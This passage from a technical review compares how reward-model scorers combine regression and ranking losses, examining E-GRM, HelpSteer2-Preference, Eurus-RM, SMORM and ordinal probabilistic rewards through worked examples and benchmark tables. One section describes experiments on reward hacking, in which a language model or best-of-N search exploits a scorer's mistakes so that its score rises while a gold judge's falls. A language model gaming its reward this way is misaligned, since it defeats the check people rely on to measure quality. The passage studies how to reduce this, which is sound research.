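Mou and colleagues report the accuracy of the values and of the order separately. On real advertising data, the average error rose from 1.0 on the training trajectories to 1.2 on held-out ones, and the share of pairs in the right order fell from 77.4 to 75.1 per cent. These figures are for the complete scorer, so they don't isolate the effect of the pairwise objective.

Another obstacle is that the gains are small. On Criteo, the best hybrid ordered 0.08 percentage points more pairs correctly than cross-entropy did. An advertising company can detect and profit from such a gain because it has billions of examples. In an experiment the size of Li and Zhu's, a gain that small would be indistinguishable from the variation between training runs.

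## How does the Huber-and-hinge scorer for reasoning paths work, and what has been shown for it?

In April 2026, Xue and colleagues described E-GRM (Efficient Generative Reward Model), a system that includes a scorer for whole reasoning paths. The scorer's training loss adds a hinge loss, for ranking, to a Huber loss, for regression. Xue and colleagues call combining regression and ranking for this purpose "an unsolved and noteworthy challenge". Sculley had combined the two for other kinds of data in 2010, so the open question was whether doing so would also help with reasoning paths.

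A generative reward model is a language model that generates written reasoning before its evaluation. E-GRM is mainly designed to reduce the computation such a model needs by limiting long reasoning to hard problems. The scorer is a separate model that selects among the long reasoning paths.

### When the system uses the scorer

E-GRM handles each problem in four steps:

1. The language model writes five answers in parallel, with different sampling settings.
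2. The software counts how many times the commonest answer appears. If at least four of the five agree (a threshold of 0.8), the system gives that answer and stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model writes eight reasoning paths.
4. The scorer gives each path a number between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the path with the highest score.

About 58 per cent of problems from the MATH dataset pass the agreement test, so the scorer affects only the other 42 per cent. It can't correct a mistake that most of the five answers share. If four of the five answers to the train problem came from multiplying 150 by 4, the system would answer 600 km without using the scorer.

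The paper's appendix describes a different test, in which the language model writes a single answer and the system then generates eight paths only if that answer contains step-by-step reasoning. In this version, the agreement test would only sort the training problems, and the language model would learn from them when to reason. Xue and colleagues don't say which version produced their results.

### The loss and its settings

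For each training problem, the scorer learns from ten responses with reference scores between 0 and 1. The threshold of the Huber loss is δ = 0.1, the margin of the hinge loss is m = 0.2, and the weight on the Huber term is α = 0.7:

loss = 0.7 × Huber + 0.3 × hinge

The hinge term uses a pair only if its reference scores differ by more than the margin, that is, if

q(A) > q(B) + 0.2

This condition keeps the two terms compatible, because exact predictions make both of them zero for any α.

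### One update

Suppose the scorer currently gives path A of the train problem 0.70 and path B 0.65. Their reference scores are 0.9 and 0.6, which differ by 0.3, so the hinge term uses the pair. A's lead of 0.05 is 0.15 short of the margin:

hinge = 0.2 − (0.70 − 0.65) = 0.15

A's score is the same as in the first example of the Huber loss, so its loss is again 0.015. B's error of 0.05 is below the threshold:

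Huber(B) = ½ × 0.05² = 0.00125

If the software adds the two Huber losses together, the total is

0.7 × (0.015 + 0.00125) + 0.3 × 0.15 ≈ 0.056

The hinge term makes up about four-fifths of this. The next table shows how strongly each weighted term pushes the two scores. A plus sign means the push raises the score.

| Path | q | s | Push from Huber | Push from hinge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
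| A | 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.07 | +0.30 | +0.37 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.035 | −0.30 | −0.335 |

Real training changes the scorer's parameters, which affect every path at once. As a simplification, suppose that each update moves the two scores directly, by a tenth of the total push. After three updates, A is at 0.81 and B at 0.56, so their gap has passed 0.2 and the hinge loss is zero. From then on, only the Huber term changes the scores, and each update removes 7 per cent of the remaining error. Both scores come within 0.01 of their targets after about 30 more updates. Without the hinge term, the gap would have taken 17 updates to reach 0.2.

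In this example, the scorer learns the order first and the values later.

### Does a weight of 0.7 favour regression?

The weight of 0.7 suggests that regression has more influence than ranking, but the table shows the opposite. Above its threshold, the Huber loss has a constant slope of δ, so its weighted push on a path is never more than 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. A pair that falls short of the margin pushes each of its two paths by 0.3, however small the shortfall. For the largest Huber push to equal the push from one such pair, α would have to satisfy

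0.1α = 1 − α

which gives α ≈ 0.91.

The balance also depends on how the software averages over paths and pairs, which the paper doesn't specify. For example, ten responses with reference scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 form 45 pairs. Of these, 28 have a gap above 0.2, and the best response belongs to seven of those 28. Early in training, when all the predictions are similar, all 28 pairs fall short of the margin.

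| How the software combines the losses | Hinge push on the best response | Largest Huber push |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over pairs, sum over paths | 2.1 | 0.07 |
| Average over 28 pairs, average over ten paths | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| One random pair per update, both terms divided by ten | 0.0075 on average | 0.007 |

The ratio ranges from 30 to 1 down to about 1 to 1. The hinge terms mostly cancel for a response near the middle of the order, because they push it away from better and worse responses at the same time. Reproducing the scorer would require knowing the averaging rule as well as α.

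### Close pairs and bad labels

The rule that keeps the terms compatible also removes every close pair from the ranking term. In the train problem, it removes only the pair B and C, whose reference scores are 0.6 and 0.5, even though B has the right answer and C has the wrong one. Suppose the scorer predicts A and D exactly but gives B 0.55 and C 0.56. It now ranks C above B, but the hinge loss is zero and the total loss is 0.002. Only the Huber term can correct this mistake, and its gradient is small when errors are this small.

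Xue and colleagues claim that the hybrid loss lets the scorer "reliably distinguish subtle differences between reasoning paths". The formula supports this claim only for differences above 0.2. Finer distinctions have to come from regression, or from features the scorer learned on pairs with larger gaps.

Best-of-N selection often depends on choosing between responses with close scores. If the reference scores of ten responses were spread at random between 0 and 1, the best would lead the second best by more than 0.2 only 11 per cent of the time. The ranking term would usually separate the best response from the poor ones but not from the second best. Real labels may be more spread out, especially if many are close to 0 or 1.

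Leaving out close pairs removes some orderings that are due to chance, but a cut-off of 0.2 is low for noisy labels. When values are Monte Carlo estimates from eight continuations, the estimates for two steps that both have a true success rate of 0.5 would still differ by more than 0.2 about 45 per cent of the time.

The hinge term also weakens the Huber loss's protection against badly wrong labels, because it forms its pairs from the same labels. Suppose the teacher model mistakenly rates path D at 0.9, and the scorer gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The Huber term pushes D up by 0.07. The wrong label also creates two pairs that wrongly rank D above B and C, and each pushes D up by 0.3. If the software sums over pairs, the wrong label has nearly ten times the effect it would have through the Huber term alone.

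### What the scores mean

Xue and colleagues don't explain how they produced the reference scores. Their appendix mentions human preference data, but several of the datasets they list record only which of two responses is better, while others also include ratings on several criteria. The paper doesn't say how either kind of label becomes a number between 0 and 1. The appendix also contains a prompt for grading responses out of ten with a language model, with a weight of 30 per cent on accuracy and 15 per cent on logical rigour. However, the paper presents this prompt as a way to collect long reasoning examples and doesn't connect it to the scorer's labels.

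Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, do explain how they turn comparisons into numbers. Their scorer produces a distribution of scores for each response, and its loss for preference data combines a regression-type term with a Bradley–Terry term. The regression-type term needs numerical targets, so they assign 0.5 to the preferred response in each pair and −0.5 to the rejected one.

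This method works with any set of comparisons, but the targets contain no more information than the comparisons. An excellent response and a mediocre one both get 0.5 if each wins its comparison. A response that wins one comparison and loses another gets two contradictory targets. If Xue and colleagues used a similar method on their 0–1 scale, with targets such as 0.75 and 0.25, every pair would pass the 0.2 cut-off, but the scorer could not learn from the regression term how good a response is.

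The source of the labels also matters because the Huber loss treats hard and soft labels differently. Suppose that paths of a certain kind are right 70 per cent of the time, and that the labels are 0 or 1. Squared error and cross-entropy would both train the scorer to give these paths 0.7. The Huber loss with δ = 0.1 has its minimum where the upward and downward pushes are equal:

0.7 × (1 − s) = 0.3 × 0.1

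This gives s ≈ 0.96. For paths that are right 30 per cent of the time, the score would be about 0.04. The scores are in the right order but far too extreme to use as probabilities. With soft labels that vary little between similar paths, the distortion is small.

The paper also claims that the hybrid loss calibrates the scorer's quality estimates, but none of its experiments measures calibration. E-GRM doesn't need calibrated scores, because it compares scores only within one problem and decides when to stop by counting matching answers. The regression term can therefore help E-GRM only by improving the gaps between scores.

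### The test against majority voting

The most direct evidence for the scorer comes from an experiment on MATH with Qwen-Instruct-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Xue and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured accuracy. The top left cell shows their baseline, which appears to have neither the agreement test nor the scorer.

| | Majority voting | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
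| Long reasoning on every problem | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Long reasoning only when answers disagree | 72.8% | 78.4% |

Replacing the scorer with majority voting lowers the full system's accuracy by 5.6 points. On the standard MATH test set of 5,000 problems, that is 280 problems, too many to be explained by chance in which problems were chosen. The scorer's effect is about the same in both rows of the table. If the bottom row differs only in how the system chooses among the eight paths, the whole gain comes from the 42 per cent of problems on which it uses the scorer, and accuracy on those problems would have to rise by about 13 points.

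Such a gain is plausible because voting works worst on these problems. The system votes only after its first five answers fail to agree, so the vote among the eight paths will often be close, and a moderately good scorer could improve on it. Xue and colleagues examined the errors by hand and report that voting often chose plausible but incorrect reasoning.

The experiment shows that this scorer is better than voting, but not that the hybrid loss is responsible. A scorer trained with the Huber loss or the hinge loss alone might also have beaten voting by five or six points. Testing this would take three scorers with the same architecture, data and training time, one for each single loss and one for the hybrid. Xue and colleagues didn't include this comparison in the April paper or in the version published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and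 they didn't try other values of α, δ or m.

The choice of loss usually changed best-of-N accuracy by a few points at most in earlier experiments that compared single losses on the same data. If the same holds here, most of the 5.6 points would come from having a trained scorer at all.

Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. The figure of 78.4 per cent appears in three tables:

| Experiment | Language model | Test problems | E-GRM accuracy |
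|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the system | 14B | MATH | 78.4% |
| Comparing two rewards | 7B | MATH | 78.4% |
| Comparing rules for when to reason | Size not given | 500 problems in arithmetic, logic and science | 78.4% |

This could be a coincidence, or some of the descriptions could be wrong. If both MATH results are correct, doubling the language model's size did not improve accuracy on MATH, although the 14B version leads the 7B version by 6.3 points on RM-Bench.

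The reported savings don't match the tables either. Xue and colleagues state that E-GRM cuts latency by 62 per cent and computation by 49 per cent compared with reasoning on every problem. In their table, latency falls from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds (35 per cent) and computation from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations (33 per cent). Computation increases by 49 per cent when the agreement test is removed. Removing the scorer also raises computation slightly, to 15.9 trillion operations, even though the system then runs one model fewer.

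These discrepancies don't overturn the reported gain over voting, but they make its exact size less certain. Xue and colleagues say they ran every experiment three times, but they don't report how much the results varied between runs. The paper doesn't link to code, trained models or the scorer's labels, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

### The scorer as a reward

E-GRM also uses the scorer to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The training data contain pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Writing r⁺ and r⁻ for the two, the reward is

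reward = s(r⁺) − s(r⁻) + β × (1 if r⁺ has the right answer, 0 otherwise)

where β sets the importance of a correct answer. If paths A and D were the pair and the scorer gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the first part of the reward would be 0.8.

E-GRM adapts a standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the language model writes several responses to a problem, and training makes each response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. E-GRM uses the fixed pairs in the dataset instead.

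If both responses and the scorer are fixed, changing the language model's parameters can't change the difference between the two scores. The scorer can then affect training only through the *advantage*, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. The paper gives no formula for the advantage, which leaves a gap in its description. For problems that need only short reasoning, the appendix lists weights of 0.7 for correctness, 0.2 for concise reasoning and 0.1 for the score difference, but the main formula has no term for conciseness.

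Xue and colleagues compared the paired reward with ordinary GRPO, using the 7B language model:

| Reward | MATH | HelpSteer2 | RMB, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 76.9 | 81.5 | 76.5 |
| Paired reward | 78.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |

The paired reward is better by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Both versions use the same scorer, so the comparison doesn't test how the scorer's training loss affects the result. A useful test would be to train the language model separately with rewards from a regression scorer, a ranking scorer and the hybrid. The hinge margin could plausibly help, because it keeps the scores of clearly different responses at least 0.2 apart, and language models learn slowly from rewards that barely differ.

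### Results on reward-model benchmarks

Xue and colleagues also tested the whole system on three benchmarks that measure whether a reward model ranks better responses above worse ones. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench contains responses with subtle errors and tests whether style misleads the model. RMB covers 49 practical situations and includes both pairwise and best-of-N tests. The largest version of E-GRM (32 billion parameters) scored higher overall on all three than the other systems in the paper's tables, and Xue and colleagues describe its RM-Bench and RMB results as state of the art.

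Xue and colleagues cite a close competitor, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), but don't include its results. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a generative reward model from Qwen language models of the same three sizes. They first taught each model to imitate reasoning from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for choosing the right response and −1 for the wrong one. RM-R1 has no separate scorer or hybrid loss. The table compares the two systems, with all scores out of 100.

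| Size | RM-Bench, E-GRM | RM-Bench, RM-R1 | RewardBench, E-GRM | RewardBench, RM-R1 | RMB, E-GRM | RMB, RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.1 | 70.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| 14B | 76.4 | 76.1 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| 32B | 79.2 | 79.1 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 74.3 | 73.0 |

On RM-Bench and RewardBench, the two systems' overall scores differ by at most 0.3 points. Their scores for separate categories, such as chat, code and safety, differ by at most 0.4 points at every size. The systems have similar base models and share some training data, which explains part of the resemblance, but the scores are still closer than one would expect from separately trained systems. Xue and colleagues don't discuss this. On RMB, E-GRM leads by 1.3 or 1.4 points. These results give little reason to think that the hybrid scorer helps E-GRM judge responses better, since a system without one does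 almost as well.

Many of the baselines are also old. The older models' scores in the RM-Bench comparison match those in *RM-Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. Chen and colleagues had already reported a score of 83.9 in 2025, with a version of RM-R1 built on a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. E-GRM appears to lead by nine points because the best of the older models scored 70.1. On RewardBench, Chen and colleagues' table lists several models above E-GRM's 91.5, including INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 95.1 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.5. Xue and colleagues include the Skywork model in their other two comparisons but not in the one on RewardBench.

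The best current scores are much higher than E-GRM's. A table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives 96.0 on RM-Bench for the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 40 million preference pairs. A 4-billion-parameter model in the same series scores 81.6, also above E-GRM's largest version. *Skill-RM* (2026), a generative system, reports 91.5. On the best-of-N part of RMB, E-GRM's largest version averages 67.2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports averages of 86.4 for its best model and 68.8 for its smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

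The Skywork models had far more preference data, so their lead doesn't show that a hybrid loss is worse. Comparing the losses would require training both kinds of scorer on the same data.

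## How else have scorers of whole answers joined ratings with comparisons?

E-GRM applies its Huber and hinge losses to the same score. Other designs train on ratings and comparisons one after the other, or use a separate output for each. Their tests mostly used general chat answers, with mathematics and code as one category among several.

### Ratings first, comparisons second

A fair test of regression against ranking needs both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. After the researchers removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner, 7,118 pairs remained.

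The comparisons add information to the ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to use the strength of a preference. Let m be 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths, and let Δ be the preferred answer's lead in score:

margin loss = −ln σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m ln σ(Δ)

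The scaled loss treats a strong preference as if the pair appeared up to three times in the data. Suppose annotators find one answer much better (m = 3), and the scorer gives it a lead of 1. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. If the scorer instead puts the better answer 3 points behind, the losses are 3.05, 9.15 and 6.00. The scaled loss therefore puts more of its weight on serious mistakes than the margin loss does. Both the scaled and margin losses keep falling as the lead grows, so neither sets a particular gap for a given strength of preference.

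The table gives RewardBench results for scorers built from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. "Reasoning" is the benchmark's category for correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and coding problems.

| Training | Overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 96.0 |
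| Regression, then Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry with margin | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 96.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss do about equally well on their own. Training on ratings first and comparisons second scores 0.7 points higher than regression alone. Wang and colleagues reached 94.1 by moving the parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them. This was the highest score on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

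The gain came from the new comparisons. When the researchers made the second-stage pairs from the helpfulness ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. The order of the stages also mattered. Regression after scaled Bradley–Terry training scored only 92.2, perhaps because the first stage had produced scores far outside the 0–4 scale.

These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues used RewardBench results to choose among saved versions of each scorer, which can inflate the scores. When they retrained the two-stage scorer without 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The reasoning scores don't clearly support the combination. Plain Bradley–Terry training scored 97.9 and the best two-stage version 96.7. Only the version with the extra parameter step did better than plain Bradley–Terry training, at 98.1.

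The second stage also loses the rating scale. The final scorer's outputs on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. The ratings gave the scorer a better starting point, but nothing in the second stage kept its scores close to the ratings, so the scores don't suit a fixed cut-off.

### A zero point for right and wrong

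In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer on reasoning paths. Their dataset, UltraInteract, contains about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at mathematics, coding and logic problems. In many of these attempts, a language model breaks the problem into steps, runs code, reads feedback and tries again, for up to five turns. Known solutions determine which attempts are correct.

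The scorer, Eurus-RM-7B, gives each attempt an unbounded score z. For a correct attempt with score z⁺ and an incorrect one with score z⁻,

loss = −ln σ(z⁺ − z⁻) − ln σ(z⁺) − ln σ(−z⁻)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the correct attempt's score above zero and the incorrect one's below it. Together they equal cross-entropy with labels of 1 and 0, so the full objective is a hybrid with equal weights.

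Suppose the correct attempt scores −1 and the incorrect one −4. The correct attempt leads by 3, so the Bradley–Terry term is only 0.05. But the second term is 1.31, because the correct attempt should score above zero.

As with the earlier pairs made from checked answers, the cross-entropy and Bradley–Terry parts of this loss have the same best gap if the correct and incorrect attempts for each problem are sampled independently.

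The zero point has a limited meaning, however, because each pair contains one correct and one incorrect attempt no matter how hard the problem is. Suppose a language model solves a problem one time in ten, and the scorer can't tell its correct attempts from its incorrect ones. Training on such pairs would lead the scorer to give each attempt a 0.5 probability of being correct, rather than 0.1. Adding ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2, to the raw score would correct this, but a developer would need to know the success rate.

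The idea for the extra terms came from work on training language models, not scorers. Yuan and colleagues found that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate scorer, made their 7-billion-parameter model worse at several reasoning tasks. Its accuracy fell from 32.6 to 28.3 per cent on MATH and from 20.0 to 8.3 per cent on LeetCode programming problems. Models tended to reason better when training ended with higher absolute rewards for the preferred solutions, not just a larger lead over the rejected ones.

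Yuan and colleagues tested whether this carried over to scorers by removing parts of the loss, and concluded that both the comparison and the absolute terms were important. They report especially strong results on reasoning tasks. They also trained on about 340,000 pairs of general answers, but applied only the Bradley–Terry term to these, so nothing in the loss sets a zero point for chat.

### Two outputs from one network

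SMORM, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, introduced in July 2025, has separate outputs for comparisons and ratings. One language model turns the problem and answer into a list of numbers, called features. Two small linear layers, or heads, read the same features. The comparison head gives one score, r, and the regression head gives a score s(k) for each attribute k, such as correctness, helpfulness or verbosity. The loss is

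−ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) + Σ (s(k) − q(k))²

where A is the preferred answer in a comparison and q(k) is an annotator's rating of an attribute. The comparisons and ratings can come from different answers, or even different datasets.

The separate heads remove the conflict over a single score. Bradley–Terry training can keep widening A's lead over B without directly changing either answer's predicted rating. But both losses still change the shared network, so they can conflict there if the two tasks require different features.

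A developer can read out a score in three ways:

- SMORM-F uses the comparison head.
- SMORM-L averages the attributes from the regression head.
- SMORM-M averages the results of the two heads.

The last option combines scores on two different scales. If the comparison scores for a problem range over ten points and the average ratings over one, the order will depend mostly on the comparison head.

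### What the theory guarantees

Zhang and colleagues support the design with a lemma and two theorems. The lemma connects squared error to preference error. Let P be the probability that the scorer assigns to A beating B under the Bradley–Terry model, and P* the probability that follows from the true scores. The slope of the logistic function is never more than ¼, so

|P − P*| ≤ ¼ |e(A) − e(B)|

where e is the error in each score. Averaging over pairs, the lemma gives

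average of |P − P*| ≤ ¼ √(2 × mean squared error)

A scorer with a small squared error therefore also has a small average error in its preference probabilities. The converse is false, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the preferences unchanged.

The factor of 2 requires the errors on the two answers to be uncorrelated. Suppose a scorer gives path A of the train problem 0.7 instead of 0.9 and path B 0.8 instead of 0.6, and errs in opposite directions by similar amounts on every pair. Its mean squared error is 0.04, which gives a bound of 0.071, but the actual error in the probability is 0.099. Replacing the 2 with a 4 gives a bound of 0.1, which holds for any pattern of errors.

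Close pairs can be ranked in the wrong order even when the bound is correct. Paths B and C have reference scores of 0.6 and 0.5, so the true probability of preferring B is 0.525. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the lemma allows an average error of 0.035. A prediction of 0.49 would be within that limit but would rank C first.

The first theorem relates the two heads. It assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, that both heads have reached their best fit, and that answers preferred in comparisons tend to have higher attribute ratings overall. Then there are constants c and ε such that, for every answer,

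average attribute score ≥ c × r − ε

A high comparison score therefore guarantees a minimum attribute score. Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why SMORM-F performed about as well as SMORM-M in their tests.

A higher minimum doesn't guarantee a higher score, though. Let c be 1 and ε be 0.3, and suppose A and B have comparison scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Their attribute averages must be at least 0.6 and 0.5, so A could average 0.6 and B 0.8. The proof also implies a maximum of c × r + ε, so the heads are certain to rank two answers the same way only when their r values differ by more than 2ε/c, or 0.6 in this example. The theorem would also hold for heads fitted to a frozen network, so it doesn't show that joint training improves the features.

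According to the second theorem, joint training gives both heads a lower mean squared error than training either alone, given enough data. The argument is that ratings and comparisons both provide information about the shared parameters, and more information makes the estimates less variable.

This depends on one set of true parameters explaining both kinds of label, and on the fitted model having no systematic error. If the people who made the comparisons liked long answers and the people who gave the ratings did not, a small network might have to fit one set of labels less well to fit the other better. The proof also shows a gain in information along one direction in the space of parameters, then assumes it for every direction. The result concerns average error, so it gives no guarantee for any particular close pair.

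The weight on the regression loss affects whether both heads benefit from joint training. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Both heads improved at 0.1 and 1. The regression head did slightly worse than one trained alone at 0.01, as did the comparison head at 10.

### SMORM's results on reasoning

The table compares each head of SMORM with the same kind of head trained alone. The scores are from RewardBench, where random guessing would score about 50.

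| Head | Base model | Comparisons | Overall, alone | Overall, joint | Reasoning, alone | Reasoning, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
| Comparison | Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| Comparison | Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 69.5 | 80.1 |
| Comparison | Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 62.4 | 74.7 |
| Regression | Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 42.3 | 53.7 |
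| Regression | Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 42.6 | 51.4 |
| Regression | Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| Regression | Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 79.7 |

Joint training raises every score in the table. The largest overall gain, from 66.0 to 79.9, comes mainly from chat (71.8 to 94.4) and safety (54.3 to 83.6), with little from reasoning.

Other changes to Bradley–Terry training often produced higher scores in the Reasoning category than SMORM's comparison head did. Label smoothing, for example, treats each comparison as if it had a small chance of being wrong, so training no longer pushes the scores apart without limit. With Gemma 2B and 400,000 comparisons, it scored 77.4 on Reasoning, compared with 70.9 for SMORM's comparison head. SMORM's comparison head had the best Reasoning score of the tested methods in only one of the four settings, Mistral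 7B with 400,000 comparisons.

The joint models also had more data, since they learned from both comparisons and ratings while the heads trained alone had only one of the two. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, Zhang and colleagues made the comparisons from the attribute ratings, so joint training added no new labels. The regression head's RewardBench score still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 on one dataset and from 50.0 to 56.3 on another.

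That result seems to conflict with *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where pairs made from ratings didn't help. The scorers' different starting points might explain this. The 3-billion-parameter regression scorer had learned almost nothing from the ratings, so a second loss on the same labels could help it use them, whereas Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter scorer already had a score of 93.0.

### Tests of reward hacking

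*Reward hacking* occurs when a language model or a best-of-N search exploits a scorer's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a second, "gold" reward model, which had 7 billion parameters and stood in for human judgement. Reward hacking shows up as a rise in the scorer's ratings while the gold model's ratings fall.

In the best-of-N test, Gemma 2B wrote up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained the scorers on data from the same source as the prompts in one version and on different data in another. When an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer was based on Gemma and trained on data from the same source, the gold score of the answers it chose fell as N increased. The gold scores of the answers chosen by SMORM-F and SMORM-M kept rising in both versions.

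In the second version, the researchers also averaged the scores of two separate models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings. In best-of-N, this pair did worse than the ordinary comparison scorer. The weaker regression model appears to have pulled the average down, which supports sharing one network rather than averaging two separate scorers.

Reinforcement learning with data from the same source gave a similar result. The gold score rose slowly and then fell with the ordinary scorer, but it rose throughout training with SMORM. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the trained language models' answers to 500 prompts. It chose the answer from the model trained with SMORM-F in 71 to 76 per cent of comparisons with the model trained with the ordinary scorer, and in 66 to 70 per cent of comparisons with the model trained with GRM, an earlier method for reducing reward hacking.

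Reward hacking was less severe with a stronger scorer. When the researchers built the scorers from Mistral 7B and trained them on data from a different source, neither the ordinary scorer nor GRM clearly showed it, although SMORM still had higher gold scores.

All these tests used general chat prompts, and both judges were language models. A test on reasoning paths could replace the gold model with a check of the final answer. This would also show whether the scorer gives high scores to convincing solutions with wrong answers.

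### Probabilities over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. A language model reads a prompt asking for a rating. The software then rescales the model's probabilities for the nine digits as the next word so that they add up to 1. The final score is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities.

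The training data can consist entirely of comparisons. If A is the better answer, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. A scale with only three ratings shows the calculation:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Path B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A wins with a 2 against a 1, or with a 3 against a 1 or a 2:

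P = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.57

The loss is 0.56. B wins with probability 0.13, and A and B tie with probability 0.30. The average ratings are 2.5 for A and 1.9 for B.

Training on comparisons alone still doesn't determine how high or low the scores are overall. The loss is zero whether A is certain to get a 9 and B an 8, or A a 2 and B a 1. But the scale has limits, and the language model already associates higher numbers with better answers. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad answers, a scorer trained only on comparisons generally put the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below.

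To set the level more firmly, the researchers labelled answers as bad, normal or good and matched these labels to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The method joins ratings to comparisons by using these ranges in the loss for a pair of answers. For a good answer paired with a bad one, a simple version of the loss would count only the cases where the first gets 7–9 and the second 1–3, so it would not favour a 9 over a 7 for the good answer. The final version, called region flooding tuning, counts a wider, triangular set of rating combinations, so that the loss again favours a higher rating for the better answer and a lower one for the worse. Answers without a quality label can still be used in ordinary comparisons.

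This pressure tends to move the scores of good answers towards 9 and those of bad ones towards 1. The three ranges have a fixed meaning, but the gap between a 7 and a 9 may reflect the training loss more than a difference in quality.

The main experiments used 130,000 general preference examples and Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The evaluation included reasoning problems from the PPE Correctness benchmark. The table shows that benchmark's MATH results next to the overall RewardBench scores.

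| Model size | MATH, comparisons only | MATH, with levels | RewardBench, comparisons only | RewardBench, with levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| 14B | 70.7 | 74.0 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| 32B | 73.2 | 76.8 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| 72B | 75.9 | 77.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 |

Quality levels helped on MATH at every size but lowered the RewardBench scores. The researchers suspect the labels caused the drop. An AI system assigned the levels, with simple manual corrections, and this works better when an answer is clearly right or wrong than it does for general chat. The gain on MATH didn't extend to all reasoning problems. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, changed by at most 0.6 points.

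With the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the ordinal loss with a Bradley–Terry loss on the same preferences lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1 per cent across the benchmarks. The paper doesn't include a scorer trained on the quality levels alone, so it is unclear how much adding the comparisons helps.

The quality levels also improved calibration. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error was 26.7 per cent for the original 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6 per cent after training on comparisons, and 5.2 per cent with quality levels. The test grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. It therefore measures confidence in a broad quality level, not how often a reasoning path with a given score reaches the right answer.

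## How are value and order joined when each step is scored?

When each step is scored, a ranking loss can compare an early step with a later one in the same path, or two candidate steps that follow the same beginning. Training then puts only the compared scores on a common scale, but best-of-N selection and search also have to compare scores from different paths.

### An order for the steps of one path

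Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-value Rankings*, derive how the steps of a path should rank. Their scorer, PQM, aims to predict each step's *value*, which is the log-odds that an ideal language model reaches the correct answer from that point. They assume that this model usually follows correct steps with another correct step, and that it succeeds more often from a correct state than from a wrong one.

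The order follows from an average. Suppose the model's next step is right 90 per cent of the time, and its chance of success is 0.8 after a right step and 0.1 after a wrong one. Its chance before the step is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

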